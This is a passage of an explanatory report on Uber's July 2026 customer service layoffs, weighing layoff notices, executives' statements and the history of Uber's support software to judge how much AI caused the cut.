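# Uber's July 2026 customer service job cuts and the role of AI

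## The July 2026 cut and the workers it affected

Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its customer service division, known internally as community operations, on 22 July 2026. It also told the division's remote employees to move to hub offices, where the company is concentrating its teams. A spokesperson said Uber wanted to "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI". Bloomberg reported that Uber had never before tied layoffs to its use of AI (*Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI*, published in Malaysia by The Star).

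In June, Uber cut 23% of the jobs in its People division, which handles human resources, and in September it announced a cut of about 10% across the whole company. The July cut is the most relevant of the three to how AI is affecting customer service work, but Uber has not disclosed the two most useful facts, which are how many people lost their jobs and what work they did. Without them, newspapers could describe a 10% cut in customer service whether Uber had replaced 4,000 people who answered refund requests with software or removed 300 managers so that software might work better later, depending on whom they counted.

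### What community operations does

The division handles problems reported by riders, drivers, couriers, delivery customers, and the restaurants and shops that sell through the app. Cole (2026), in *Uber Cuts 10% of Customer Service Team as AI Reshapes CX Operations*, describes it as responsible for customer and platform support across Uber's marketplace. Its staff cover different businesses, regions and languages, according to *Uber 裁員一成客服團隊，直說導入 AI 就是主因* (2026), a report from Taiwan's TechNews.

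Much of the work in Uber's customer service division is writing support material rather than answering users. Karpis (2025), in *How Uber is Leveraging GenAI for 'Zero Touch' and 'One Touch' Customer Support*, interviewed Hadley Ferguson, who ran the division's content team of more than 200 people. The team writes the help articles that users read in the app or on the web, the guidance that support staff consult while handling a request, and the material that Uber's AI support systems draw on. *How Uber creates a unified knowledge ecosystem with generative AI*, a customer story from Writer, which sold Uber a tool for drafting these texts, reports about five million pieces of support material, including more than a million saved replies (standard answers to common questions) and more than 50,000 help articles. Ferguson's colleague Peter Tu started at Uber as a support specialist and later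 moved into producing this material, which also counts as customer service.

The industry usually calls a person who answers requests an "agent", but an AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses steps and uses other programs to complete a task. "Support representative" is therefore a clearer name for the person. Software can close a request with no human involved, which is an automated resolution. Ferguson's example was a simple payment or account concern. Software can also serve as an assistive tool, summarising the case or drafting a reply for a support representative who then deals with the customer. Support staff call it an escalation when software passes a request to a person, or when one person passes it to a more senior one.

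Uber had about 34,000 employees at the end of 2025, according to Holt's *Uber is cutting around 3,000 jobs in the name of efficiency* (2026). By 30 June 2026, three weeks before the July cut, it had about 36,600, according to the public filing cited in Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026). These totals exclude Uber's roughly 10 million drivers, whom the company classes as independent contractors, as The Next Web's *Uber cuts nearly a quarter of its HR division* explains. The July cut took no work from drivers, but it reduced the staff of the division they contact when a payment goes missing.

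Many companies also outsource customer support to other firms, whose own employees answer customers. A customer who writes to Uber Help may not know which kind of worker replied. The distinction matters a lot when counting jobs, because a company can shrink its outsourced support without laying off any of its own employees.

### What the layoff notices record

Bloomberg reported that Uber does not publish the size of community operations, so the number of people affected "stays unclear", according to The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs and, for the first time, blames AI* (2026). The closest thing to a count comes from notices under the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. States publish the notices, and several websites collect them.

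These sites list 41 people for the July cut, all in San Francisco. LayoffTracker's *Uber Technologies Inc layoffs in 2026* has three entries, for 26, 14 and 1, all effective 21 September. The 26 worked at 1655 3rd Street, and Uber filed their notice on 22 July, the day it announced the cut, according to LayoffTracker's *Uber Technologies Inc* page for that filing. The 14 were remote employees whom Uber had assigned to the same address, and LayoffTracker also dates their notice to 22 July. The last person worked at 1725 3rd Street, according to WARN Firehose's *Uber Layoffs & WARN Notices*. *Visa to Lay Off Nearly 7% of Its Workforce* (Wright, 2026), a Los Angeles Times story on several Californian employers, reports 41 layoffs across three San Francisco offices, but the third "office" was probably this remote group.

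Two cautions apply to the 41. LayoffTracker's entries don't name a division, so the link to community operations rests on the date and on press reports that put the two together. It is a strong link, but some of the 41 could have worked elsewhere in the company. The trackers' yearly totals also need care. LayoffTracker gives 73 workers for 2026 as it stood before the September notices, but 32 of those have August dates, and the filings for at least five of the 32 go back to June. Anyone who reads 73 as the size of the July cut has added in earlier layoffs. (The table at WARN Firehose even has rows for Auberge du Soleil, a Napa Valley resort, apparently because the letters "uber" sit inside "Auberge".)

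The 41 jobs are very unlikely to be the whole of the July cut, though a headline from TheStreet, reproduced by WARN Firehose, may have given some readers that impression by saying Uber cut "dozens of jobs". If 41 jobs were 10% of the division, the division would have had 410 people. Ferguson's content team alone had more than 200, which would leave roughly 200 people to manage support worldwide, around the clock, and to answer every request that Uber handled in-house.

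The remaining jobs must have been cut in places where WARN notices do not apply. The notices cover only the United States, and the law there concerns plant closings and mass layoffs, so a company that dismisses five people in one city and eight in another may have nothing to file. Larger Uber layoffs outside California have led to filings before. Kadoa's *Uber Technologies Layoffs & WARN Notices* lists one from May 2020 for 283 workers in Phoenix, Arizona. There was no filing of that kind in July 2026, which suggests that Uber did not close a big American support centre. The lack of a filing is not evidence of what happened in Asia, Europe or Latin America, and the content team alone had staff in all three.

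The September cut gives some idea of how little of a global layoff a notice for one address can cover. Kadoa's *Uber Technologies, Inc* page for 1655 3rd Street shows a notice for 151 workers, filed on 15 September. *Humpday Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) put the September cut at 3,300 jobs worldwide. The building had accounted for most of the July list, but its September notice covered fewer than one in twenty of the jobs cut that month.

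There is even less information about other countries. Samfiru Tumarkin LLP's *Uber Cutting Customer Service Jobs in 2026, Calling Staff Back to Offices*, a note by a Canadian employment law firm, says it was unclear whether anyone in Uber's Canadian workforce, which LinkedIn counts at more than 3,100, had lost a job. Bloomberg, The Next Web and the Los Angeles Times all relied on the spokesperson and on a memo by Megha Yethadka, the vice president in charge of the division, and none quoted anyone who had been dismissed. Without such accounts, it is hard to say whether the cut fell on support representatives, their managers, or the people who write the help pages.

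### The order to move to a hub office

Uber asked some remote employees who kept their jobs to relocate. Its spokesperson said the request followed the company's existing return-to-office rule, which had required three days a week in the office since June 2025. Samfiru Tumarkin LLP describes the request as an order to move to a city with an Uber office, which is a broader term than "hub office". The difference could determine whether an employee who lives near one of Uber's minor offices has to move.

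Uber named no hubs in the published version of its July statement. In September the company said it would concentrate most teams in San Francisco and New York, and it limited remote work to about 1% of staff. Community operations is unlikely to fit that pattern fully because it serves users in many languages and time zones, so its hubs probably include cities abroad.

The relocation order matters for the count because some people who are told to move will leave instead. Their departures would come on top of the 10% and would not look like layoffs. The number is unknown, and Uber has not said how many of the division's employees worked remotely. The California notices include 14 remote workers, a third of the San Francisco list, but they are not a sample of people who refused to move, since Uber filed their notice on the day of the announcement, before anyone had time to refuse. A support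 representative who resigns rather than move loses the job because of office policy, not software, even if Uber later decides that software can cover the vacancy.

### Outsourced support and the meaning of 10%

Writer says Uber has about 40,000 customer support representatives, which is more than its total number of employees at the end of 2025 or in June 2026. Even if all 34,000 employees worked in support, about 6,000 representatives would have to be outsourced. The real number of outsourced representatives must be far higher, because most of Uber's work is not customer support.

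The 40,000 figure still deserves some suspicion, because it is a round number given without a source on a supplier's undated marketing page. Ferguson had been at Uber for eleven years when she spoke to Writer, and for twelve when Karpis interviewed her in January 2025. She also told Writer that her team had committed to having a first use of generative AI in place by the first quarter of 2024. The interview with Writer therefore dates from about 2024, some two years before the July cut. Since then, Uber's business may have grown and its software may have taken over some of the requests, so the number in July 2026 could be higher or lower than 40,000. Writer also does not say who employs these people. The arithmetic strongly suggests that most of them work for outside firms, but this is an inference.

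The table shows what a 10% cut would mean for divisions of different sizes. The sizes are illustrations, not estimates. The last two columns assume 40,000 representatives in all. The third column treats everyone in the division as a support representative, which certainly overstates their number, and the fourth assumes that every job lost was a representative's.

| Assumed size of community operations | Jobs lost at 10% | Outsourced representatives | Fall in the number of people answering requests |
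|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 300 | 37,000 | 0.8% |
| 8,000 | 800 | 32,000 | 2.0% |
| 15,000 | 1,500 | 25,000 | 3.8% |

Even the highest of these calculations, which assumes that every dismissed employee was a support representative, gives a drop of less than 4% in the number of people who answer Uber's customers. A 10% drop would have required cutting 4,000 representatives, more than a tenth of Uber's employees. The company did not announce cuts on that scale until September, and that total covered all its divisions.

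The fall could also have been zero. Yethadka complained in the memo of an organisation that was "too complex and siloed", which is usually a complaint about management structure and overlapping teams. The San Francisco notices loosely fit this reading. Uber has tens of thousands of support representatives around the world and little reason to keep many of them in one of the most expensive cities in the United States, so the 41 people on the list may well have been managers, analysts or programme staff. This is a guess based on their location, as Uber has published no breakdown by role.

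The number of people answering customers could equally have fallen by much more than the July cut implies. If Uber's AI agents had begun to close a tenth of the requests that outsourced representatives used to handle, Uber could buy fewer hours from its contractors. No Uber employee would lose a job, Uber would send California no notice, and the contractors might move their staff to other clients or lay them off themselves. Neither the spokesperson's published statement nor the published lines of the memo mention outsourced support. The contractors' staffing on the Uber account, which Uber and the contractors know, would be better evidence of AI's effect on the work than the 10% figure.

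## How Uber explained its cuts in June, July and September 2026

Uber has not published its contractors' staffing figures, so the public evidence for AI's role in the July cut is mostly what the company's managers and spokespeople said. Their account changed over the year. In June a spokesperson denied that AI had anything to do with job cuts in human resources. In July Uber listed AI among the aims of the customer service cut. In September Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, announced a far larger cut and did not mention AI in his memo. He and his finance chief had told investors in May and August that AI would let Uber hire more slowly.

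### Yethadka's memo of 22 July

The fullest explanation of the July cut came from Megha Yethadka, who runs community operations, in a memo to her division. Bloomberg published only a few lines of it, which The Star reprinted. Yethadka wrote that the organisation had become "too complex and siloed", though it had made "some strides" in using AI. She added that "to unlock this potential, we need an effective organisation to layer AI on", because "we cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes". By this reasoning, Uber had to change the organisation before it could make larger gains from AI.

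It is easy to see how fragmented processes could get in the way of AI. Suppose that two delivery teams in different countries have different rules for refunding a cold meal, and different saved replies to go with them. A support representative learns the local version and gets on with the job. Software meant to handle refunds everywhere needs someone to write instructions for each version, connect it to the right records and test it separately. Some of the division's millions of support texts surely overlap or conflict. Giving one team charge of refunds would make the work of automating them much smaller. (The refund example is invented, as the published lines describe no particular process.)

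Fragmented processes alone don't justify a 10% cut, because a company can merge two teams and keep everyone in them. Yethadka needs another premise, for example that many of her staff spent their days coordinating between silos and would have little to do once the silos were gone. Khosrowshahi gave a reason of this kind for the September cut. The published lines of the July memo contain no such reason, and no explanation of why the figure was 10%.

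Yethadka also did not claim, in those lines, that software was already answering the requests that the dismissed employees used to handle, and her wording suggests that it was not. "Some strides" would understate the progress of technology that had just made a tenth of her division redundant, and if Uber still has to "unlock" AI's potential, it has not yet used it. If AI had already taken over the work, the fragmented processes could not have been much of an obstacle to it.

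Anyone who uses the memo as evidence that AI replaced workers has to argue that Yethadka meant something she did not write. She could have believed that AI had taken over some requests and would take over many more after the reorganisation. Uber was already using AI in customer support by then, including an AI agent for fare disputes. A manager writing to people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs also has good reason not to tell them that AI was the cause.

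Her actual claim may be worse for the people who stayed, because if the reorganisation had to come first, then in July most of AI's effect on customer support jobs was still to come. Nothing in the memo rules out further cuts beyond the 10%.

### The spokesperson's three aims and the headlines

The spokesperson's statement is even less specific. It lists AI last of three aims, after simpler operations and in-person work, though the order may mean nothing. The phrase "continue to embrace AI" describes something Uber was already doing, so it doesn't clearly identify AI as the cause of a particular layoff.

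Bloomberg's claim that Uber had tied layoffs to AI for the first time is fair if "tied" means that the company mentioned both in one sentence. Other outlets went further. Moon (2026), in *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*, wrote for the technology site Engadget that Uber had made the layoffs "in favor of using AI", which describes replacing people with software. Taiwan's TechNews claimed in its headline that Uber had admitted that bringing in AI was the main reason. In the published remarks, at least, nobody at Uber had ranked the reasons for the layoffs.

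HRD's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service staff to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026), an article for human resources managers, opens by reporting that Uber cited AI efficiency "as the primary driver". A few paragraphs later, after quoting the memo, it cautions that Uber "is not describing AI as something that simply replaces workers". The second reading is better. The headline writers picked the last of the spokesperson's aims, but the first, simplifying Uber's operations, would have been at least as accurate.

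### The same complaint in June and September

Uber gave much the same diagnosis for all three of its 2026 cuts.

| | June cut | July cut | September cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date announced | 3 June | 22 July | 2 September |
| Unit | People division (human resources, recruitment, workplace facilities, culture) | Community operations | Whole company |
| Share of jobs | 23% | 10% | About 10% |
| Number of jobs | Fewer than 340 | Not disclosed | About 3,300 |
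| Complaint about the organisation | "too complex and fragmented" | "too complex and siloed" | "more layers, more coordination, more fragmented ownership" |
| What Uber said of AI | Unrelated to the cut | Last of the spokesperson's three aims; the memo called for a better organisation "to layer AI on" | Nothing in the chief executive's memo |
| Office rules | Remote staff to work in the office three days a week | Remote staff to move to a hub office | Most remote staff to move to an office; about 1% of employees to stay remote |

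The June cut came three weeks after Uber promoted Jill Hazelbaker, a longtime executive, to president and chief corporate affairs officer. She had overseen marketing, policy and communications, and her new post added safety operations and the People division, whose previous leaders had both left during the year, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Cuts 23% of People Division as New President Takes Over*. Many of the jobs cut were senior. In her memo to the affected teams, Hazelbaker complained of "overlapping responsibilities, unclear ownership" and teams that worked too far from the businesses they supported. In a separate memo to company leaders, Khosrowshahi called the changes necessary "to maximize the effectiveness of the People team".

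A spokesperson also said that the June cut affected less than 1% of Uber's 34,000 employees. That means Uber cut fewer than 340 jobs, from a division that had fewer than about 1,500 people before the cut. Uber did not publish an equivalent percentage for the July cut, so outsiders cannot make the same estimates for community operations.

Hazelbaker does not appear to have been behind the July cuts, although Bloomberg's report that month also mentioned the new president. Her promotion left Uber with two presidents, according to Axios' *Uber now has 2 presidents to lead platform expansion* (2026), and Uber's profile page, *Jill Hazelbaker*, does not list community operations among her responsibilities. The July memo came from Yethadka. Hazelbaker did run communications, however, so the spokesperson who denied a link to AI in June and the one who brought AI up in July presumably both worked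 in her organisation. The change was therefore probably deliberate, rather than the result of two departments having different habits.

OpenAI announced on 3 November that it had hired Hazelbaker from Uber as chief corporate affairs officer, starting in early December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, Fortune). Her move is weak evidence about the layoffs, because she had turned the job down in the spring and the one cut she announced herself was the one in which Uber denied that AI was involved.

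Uber's claim that the June cuts were unrelated to AI is stronger than its other statements support. The Next Web pointed out that Uber was insisting on this only a month after saying it would slow its hiring because of AI. The People division includes recruitment, and a company that plans to hire fewer people needs fewer recruiters. If AI was the reason for the slower hiring, it may have been an indirect reason for some of the June job losses, even though no software did the recruiters' work. Uber did not describe the cut that way, and it had cut recruiters before, in 2023.

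### The September cut

On 2 September Uber announced its largest cut since May 2020. In that earlier cut it shed 6,700 jobs, nearly a quarter of its staff, as the pandemic reduced travel. In *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, Khosrowshahi (2026) told employees that revenue had nearly tripled in a little over five years and that the growth had brought too much coordination. Staff had complained in internal surveys that debates took too long and that nobody knew who had the right to decide.

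Khosrowshahi's remedies were mostly about management. Uber removed jobs that consisted mainly of coordinating other people's work and gave the remaining managers larger teams. It reduced the number of employees seven or more layers below the chief executive by 20%, and nearly halved the number of "micro-teams", in which a manager has only one or two direct reports. A company representative told Bloomberg that the total number of managers would fall by 20%, although The National reported that some of these would stay at Uber without a team to manage. Khosrowshahi also merged the three teams that ran delivery for restaurants, for shops and for businesses that use Uber's couriers under their own brand.

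The memo details the location policy that the July statement had left vague. Only global teams would go to New York and San Francisco. Regional and local teams would have their own hubs, as would technology teams, so Uber could spread community operations over several kinds of hub. The July relocation order therefore looks like an early case of a company-wide policy, and AI is not needed to explain it. Uber had already called remote human resources staff back to the office in June, when it was denying that AI played any role in the cut.

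Khosrowshahi wrote that "it was better to make one big shift rather than multiple small ones", which is odd because Uber had made two smaller shifts in the previous three months. He may have been thinking only of the September changes. Or June and July may have been trial runs for a reorganisation that the leadership already had in mind, in which case the July cut had more to do with that plan than with customer support specifically. The shared vocabulary in Uber's explanations makes the second possibility plausible, but no Uber executive has confirmed it.

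The memo did not mention AI, so reporters gave their own reasons for the cut. In the Reuters report *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID*, Sriram noted that Khosrowshahi had not blamed AI, unlike several other technology executives, and presented the cut as a response to competition from robotaxis. Holt wrote for Engadget that this cut was "in the name of efficiency", whereas in July the site had described Uber as laying people off in favour of AI. The National acknowledged that the memo did not mention AI but reported, without naming a source, that the changes were "also driven by a desire to use more of the technology". This could well be right, since the article draws on Bloomberg's reporting and Uber had said similar things in May, but it carries less weight than a statement from someone at the company.

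(The National's headcount also needs correcting. It reported that the cut would bring Uber below 30,000 employees. Uber had about 36,600 at the end of June, so the loss of 3,300 would leave about 33,300, unless several thousand more people had gone for other reasons.)

It is not publicly known whether community operations lost more jobs in September. Khosrowshahi did not name the division, but he presented the delivery merger and a smaller one in engineering only as examples. The National described the customer service cuts as having happened earlier in the year, which suggests that its reporters had not heard of a second round there. However, the targets for layers and micro-teams covered the whole company, and the division's own head had called it too complex six weeks before. It therefore probably had layers or micro-teams to cut, and some further losses among its managers seem more likely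 than not. Nothing in the memo suggests that Uber cut support representatives again.

### What executives told investors about AI and hiring

The executives' remarks to investors are more specific about AI than any of the layoff announcements. On the earnings call of 6 May, John Colantuoni, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, asked whether Uber saw AI as supplementing existing processes or replacing them. Khosrowshahi did not choose between the two, but said that AI gave employees "superpowers" and that Uber was spending more on it, which "will be offset by slower head count growth", according to the transcript, Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He argued that if every employee could get 20% or 50% more done, it would be well worth hiring fewer people and buying more AI.

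Balaji Krishnamurthy, the finance chief, said that Uber had underestimated the new AI tools when it set its 2026 budget in November 2025. It had since raised its spending on them and was "trading that off" against additional staff.

Later reports shortened this statement to say that Uber was slowing its hiring because of AI. That is accurate, but it leaves out that AI can reduce hiring in two ways. It can let each employee do more, so the company needs fewer new ones, or it can cost so much that the company has less money for salaries, whether or not the software is any good. Khosrowshahi and Krishnamurthy described both at once. Most of their examples came from engineering, where AI agents by then produced about 10% of the code that Uber added to its systems. In his answer, Khosrowshahi also mentioned the legal and marketing teams, but not customer support.

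A company can also slow the growth of its workforce for years without laying anyone off. The number of open jobs on Uber's website fell from more than 800 in early June to more than 500 in late July, which fits what the executives had promised. But job listings are a rough measure, and neither executive had told investors in May to expect cuts to existing staff.

Colantuoni returned to the subject on 5 August, two weeks after the July cut, and asked what had allowed Uber to add fewer people than planned. According to the transcript in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Krishnamurthy gave two separate reasons. One was AI, where he said Uber was still "very early". He said engineers were each producing twice as much code, by the company's current measure. He called customer support "a clear area where we should be able to" improve service quality and reduce costs, and named marketing as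 another. He concluded that all of this should let Uber "moderate the pace of hiring".

His other reason was "organizational effectiveness", which included the job cuts. He said Uber reviewed the structure of its organisations from time to time, and "through the quarter" it had cut headcount by about 10% to 20% in "a couple of organizations". He called the savings "modest in the grand scheme of things".

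The second quarter ended on 30 June, three weeks before the July cut, so on a strict reading Krishnamurthy's remarks did not cover community operations. CX Dive (2026), a trade publication on customer service, nevertheless took them to include the July cut. It also credited the remarks to Khosrowshahi, although the transcript shows that Krishnamurthy made them, and gave the day of the 5 August call as Thursday, when it was a Wednesday.

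Despite these slips, CX Dive is probably right about what Krishnamurthy meant. By early August Uber had announced cuts to two divisions, one of 23% and one of 10%. That matches "a couple of organizations" and comes close to his range. The June cut alone would be a single organisation and would fall outside the range. As a finance chief answering a question aloud in August, he could easily have stretched "the quarter" by three weeks. He might also have been referring to smaller cuts that Uber never announced, so the transcript doesn't settle the point.

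If Uber's finance chief did mean the July cut, he classed it as a reorganisation and discussed AI separately, even though investors would have been glad to hear that AI was already saving money on staff. If he did not, he gave no explanation of the July cut on that call. Either way, he did not tell investors that AI had replaced people in customer support. He said Uber "should be able to" reduce the cost of support, and companies choose such words with care. The head of investor relations had opened the call with the standard warning that some statements were forward-looking and that listeners should not rely on them unduly.

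(One line of the transcript makes little sense as printed. Krishnamurthy appears to say that gains from AI should allow Uber to moderate "head count reductions". CX Dive has "additions", which was the word in Colantuoni's question and is almost certainly what he meant.)

### How much the statements can prove

Company statements are good evidence of what managers intend. Yethadka had the authority to reorganise her division, and if she wrote that she wanted a simpler structure to use more AI, there is little reason to doubt it. The statements are much weaker evidence of why particular people lost their jobs, because Uber chose what to mention each time and had reasons both to mention AI and to leave it out.

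Mentioning AI can make a layoff sound like a plan for the future, which may please investors, but it can also anger employees, customers and politicians. Khosrowshahi was well aware of that risk. On the August call he spoke of lawmakers' worries about job losses from AI and driverless cars, and of the "huge public blowback" against AI companies' data centres. Four weeks later he announced 3,300 job cuts without mentioning AI, which may be because it had nothing to do with them or because he saw no benefit in bringing it up. His silence in September and the few words about AI in July therefore don't show what part, if any, AI played in either round of cuts.

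In June Uber cut 23% of a division because it was too complex and fragmented, and said that AI was not involved. By the company's own account, those problems were enough to justify a cut proportionally more than twice as deep as the one in July. It is therefore hard to argue from these statements that community operations would have kept all its staff without AI. AI may still have affected the timing or size of the July cut, or led Uber's leaders to think customer support was worth reorganising before other divisions. The last possibility is quite believable given Krishnamurthy's view that support was a clear area for savings.

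The most credible statements are the ones that didn't flatter the company. Yethadka wrote that her division had made "some strides" and that its processes were too fragmented for the technology to spread, which an executive trying to present Uber as a leader in AI would not have written. Krishnamurthy, the finance chief, could have claimed large savings from the job cuts but called them modest. Both remarks are consistent with Uber expecting a lot from AI in customer support and not yet getting it. But neither executive said how many requests Uber's software was already closing without a human, and that number would do more to clarify AI's role in the cuts than all five of the company's public explanations.

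## How Uber uses AI to answer support requests

Uber has not published a count of automated resolutions, so the best guide to how much work AI was doing by the July cut is what the company's engineers have written about the software since about 2017. For most of those years, AI sorted requests and suggested answers, and a support representative decided what to do. The best-documented exception is an AI agent that settles fare disputes. Uber described it to investors two weeks after the cut.

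### From the help menu to a support representative

Many requests begin in the app's help menu, where the customer picks the type of problem from a branching list. Uber engineer Harsh Shah explained in about 2017 that the company preferred this to an open-ended email because the menu takes the customer only a few seconds and the support representative doesn't have to write back to ask what happened. The representative's screen also shows details of the trip. Shah credited this platform with helping representatives handle written requests 55% faster by 2016.

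Some requests never reached a person even then. Late in 2015 many riders wrote in to ask for their own rating, so Uber let them look it up in the app. A later feature asked riders why they thought a cancellation fee was unfair, checked the answer against fixed rules, such as whether the driver had failed to arrive after a long wait, and refunded the fee if the case met them. Uber had this automated process running, without a language model, about nine years before the July cut.

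Drivers could also get help in person at more than 600 Greenlight Hubs, which are service centres unrelated to the hub offices in the July relocation order. Support representatives handled everything else by message or phone.

### COTA, the sorting system of 2018

In 2017, Uber's support representatives had to pick the right issue type for each request from thousands and then choose one of more than 1,000 possible solutions. Uber built the Customer Obsession Ticket Assistant, or COTA, to narrow the choice (Customer Obsession is the team behind Uber's support technology, and a ticket is a logged request). *COTA* (Zheng, Wang and Molino, 2018) describes the first version. When a request arrived, the system collected the customer's message, the trip data and the menu choices, and a model scored every possible solution. When a representative opened the request, the system checked whether anything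 had changed and then displayed the three highest-scoring solutions. The representative chose one and replied.

The scoring used techniques older than today's language models. The software counted the words in the message, gave more weight to distinctive ones, and condensed the counts into a list of numbers, t, that represented the message's topics. For each solution, it made a similar list, T, from the past requests that solution had settled. It then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists, T·t / (|T||t|), which is 1 when they have the same topics in the same proportions and 0 when they have no topic in common. A second model combined this score with the trip data to predict whether the solution fitted the request.

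Uber tested COTA by randomly assigning thousands of support representatives to work with or without its suggestions on requests in English. The suggestions cut handling time by about 10%, and customer satisfaction often rose by a few percentage points. Zheng and colleagues also write that COTA enabled quick resolution of more than 90% of incoming requests. That figure is not a rate of automation, because a person still chose the solution in the system they describe.

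The second version replaced the topic lists with a neural network. *Scaling Uber’s Customer Support Ticket Assistant (COTA) System with Deep Learning* (Somasundaram, Hermann and Williams, 2018) reports that the new model's top suggestion was right 65% of the time for the issue type, up from 49%, and 55% of the time for the reply, up from 47%. In a randomised test of about a month, handling time fell by another 6.6%. If the two gains compound, COTA cut handling time per request by roughly 16%.

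A first guess that is wrong 45% of the time is useful to a person who can reject it, but too unreliable to send straight to customers. *COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018), a research paper on both versions, also presented the system as a way to help support representatives. Somasundaram and colleagues hoped to automate answers only to requests for standard information, such as how to change a profile picture. They estimated that these made up perhaps "a few percent" of the total.

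### The move to live chat

From 2019 to early 2023, Uber handled only 1% of support contacts by live chat. In-app messages, where the customer waits for a reply, accounted for 58%, and most of the rest were phone calls. Uber wanted more chat because a support representative can handle several chats at once but only one phone call, and because chat is easier to automate, according to its article *Building Scalable, Real-Time Chat to Improve Customer Experience* (about February 2024).

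As traffic grew on Uber's old chat system, up to 46% of the signals meant to notify a representative's browser of a waiting customer failed to arrive. Uber's managers could see idle representatives and full queues at the same time and couldn't tell whether they had too many staff or a software fault. In the replacement system, a routing service finds a suitable representative, reserves the request for that person and sends it to their browser. If the browser doesn't confirm receipt, the service tries someone else. The failure rate fell to about 0.45%, and chat grew to about 36% of the contacts that went to support representatives.

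Little of this is AI, but it could have reduced the need for staff as much as COTA did. A company that fixes a fault like this one can serve the same customers with fewer staff hours. An outsider who saw the headcount fall in 2024 might well have attributed the drop to a chatbot.

Uber's planning and test figures also make Writer's report of 40,000 support representatives a good deal more plausible. The chat team equated 40% of contacts with 1.5 million a week, which implies 3.75 million a week in total. For 40,000 people, that is about 94 each, or 19 per working day. When Uber tested the new system, about 2,000 representatives handled 40,000 contacts a day, or 20 each. The close match may be partly luck, because one of these figures is a target and another comes from a supplier's marketing.

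### Tools that summarise cases and draft replies

Uber first used language models in this system to assist support representatives. Uber's *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (2024) describes how a model lists the customer's problems, and the mood that went with each, when a chatbot hands the conversation to a representative, who then doesn't have to read the whole exchange. After the case closes, a model also writes the record of it, which cut the time spent on manual summaries by 80%.

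Uber found 97% of the summaries useful but did not explain who judged them or how. Representatives replied six seconds faster. Over several million contacts, that saves thousands of hours, but it is a small part of the time a person spends on each complaint.

In the same post, Uber reported about 20 million summaries a week, which is hard to believe. That would average 33 a second, but Uber sent its summary requests through a shared gateway that peaked at 25 queries a second and handled 16 million a month for the whole company. The figure is also more than five times the number of weekly contacts in the chat team's plans. Uber may have meant a longer period than a week.

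The tools covered more tasks by early 2025. *Transforming Customer Support @Uber Using Generative AI* (Kumar, 2025), a proposal for a conference talk, describes chatbots for common questions and a "co-pilot" that summarises the case, drafts the reply and finds the relevant policy. In OpenAI's *Uber enables outstanding on-demand experiences with AI* (2025), Jai Malkani, who led product work for Uber's support technology, also mentioned automated investigations. Ferguson, the head of the content team, described this approach to Karpis as "one touch", meaning AI gathers the facts and then a person provides the solution.

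"One touch" can reduce the need for staff even if it resolves no requests automatically. If each request takes 10% less time, the same number of requests takes 10% fewer hours. But Uber's trips rose 18% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and if support requests rose at the same rate, Uber would need about 6% more hours even after the saving. Assistive tools may therefore have let Uber avoid adding support representatives rather than dismiss any.

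### Rewriting policies for a model

A language model can't reliably answer questions about Uber's refund rules unless someone supplies them. The usual method is retrieval, in which software searches a library for passages that seem relevant to the customer's message and adds them to the model's input. The model then generates its answer from those passages. If the library contains two versions of a rule, the search may return either.

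Ferguson told Writer that when people at Uber began proposing uses for generative AI in early 2023, the material the AI would depend on was "extremely fragmented and decentralized". Uber kept its millions of support texts across five to ten platforms. Her colleague Peter Tu added that much of the useful knowledge was "tribal", meaning experienced staff in each region knew it but nobody had written it down in a form others could use. Writer was selling a product to fix these problems, so it had an incentive to publish the complaints. They are still the best support for Yethadka's memo, because Ferguson and Tu made them about two years before Uber had a customer service layoff to justify.

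The content team planned to write each text once, in English, and publish it everywhere, with translations and local versions. It loaded legal wording and style guides for different markets into Writer's software, which then drafted saved replies and help articles to match. Each article had a fixed form, with a title, a paragraph explaining the policy and a prompt giving the customer's next step. A regular structure is easier for a model to produce, and probably easier for it to use afterwards.

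An AI agent has to act, so it needs more than a clearly written policy. Malkani said that Uber's AI turned complex policies into "actionable routines". Uber hasn't published one, but if a policy told staff to refund riders for unreasonable detours, a routine would have to define an unreasonable detour, list the records that prove it, set the largest refund that software may grant, and name the team that handles larger ones. Somebody has to make those decisions, and a vague policy works fairly well with experienced representatives because they make them every day, though not always in the same way.

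The work was far from finished in January 2025. Ferguson told Karpis that the approved legal wording about drivers and couriers differed between states and countries, and that her team still kept it consistent by hand. The team was also piloting a tool that read plans for new products and identified changes that support staff would need to know about. If the July dismissals included members of the content team, they could have slowed the preparation that Yethadka said AI required.

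### A disputed fare, step by step

Suppose a rider accepts a $24 fare but pays $33 because the driver took a longer route. The rider opens the help menu, selects the trip and objects to the extra $9.

Under a fixed workflow, Uber would decide in advance what to check, as it does with its cancellation fee feature. For fares, a rule might grant a refund whenever the driver covered at least 20% more distance than planned and the rider had not added a stop. Such a rule costs little to run and treats everyone alike, but it can test only the conditions its designers thought of. It would refund a 25% detour around a closed bridge, where the driver did nothing wrong, but not a 15% detour by a driver who missed the same exit twice, even if the rider's message explained what happened.

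In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi told investors that the company was deploying AI agents instead of relying on "predefined workflows". He gave the example of fare disputes in English-speaking markets. The AI agent calls Uber's mapping and GPS tools, reconstructs the trip, investigates the route and settles eligible disputes from start to finish.

In the rider's case, the AI agent might retrieve the GPS record, detect that the car left the highway, and check whether the bridge ahead was open. If it was, the agent might read the rider's comment about the missed exit and search the GPS record for a loop. Each result determines the next check, which is the main difference from the fixed workflow. The table separates what Uber has described from what this example adds.

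| Step | Fixed workflow (illustration) | AI agent | Basis for the AI agent column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Rider selects the trip and the problem | Rider does the same, or explains the problem in chat | Illustration, based on Uber's general support system |
| Trip data | Software reads preset fields, such as distance | AI agent calls mapping and GPS tools to reconstruct the trip | Uber's description |
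| Investigation | Software applies each rule in order | AI agent examines the route and chooses further checks | Uber's description for the route; illustration for the order of checks |
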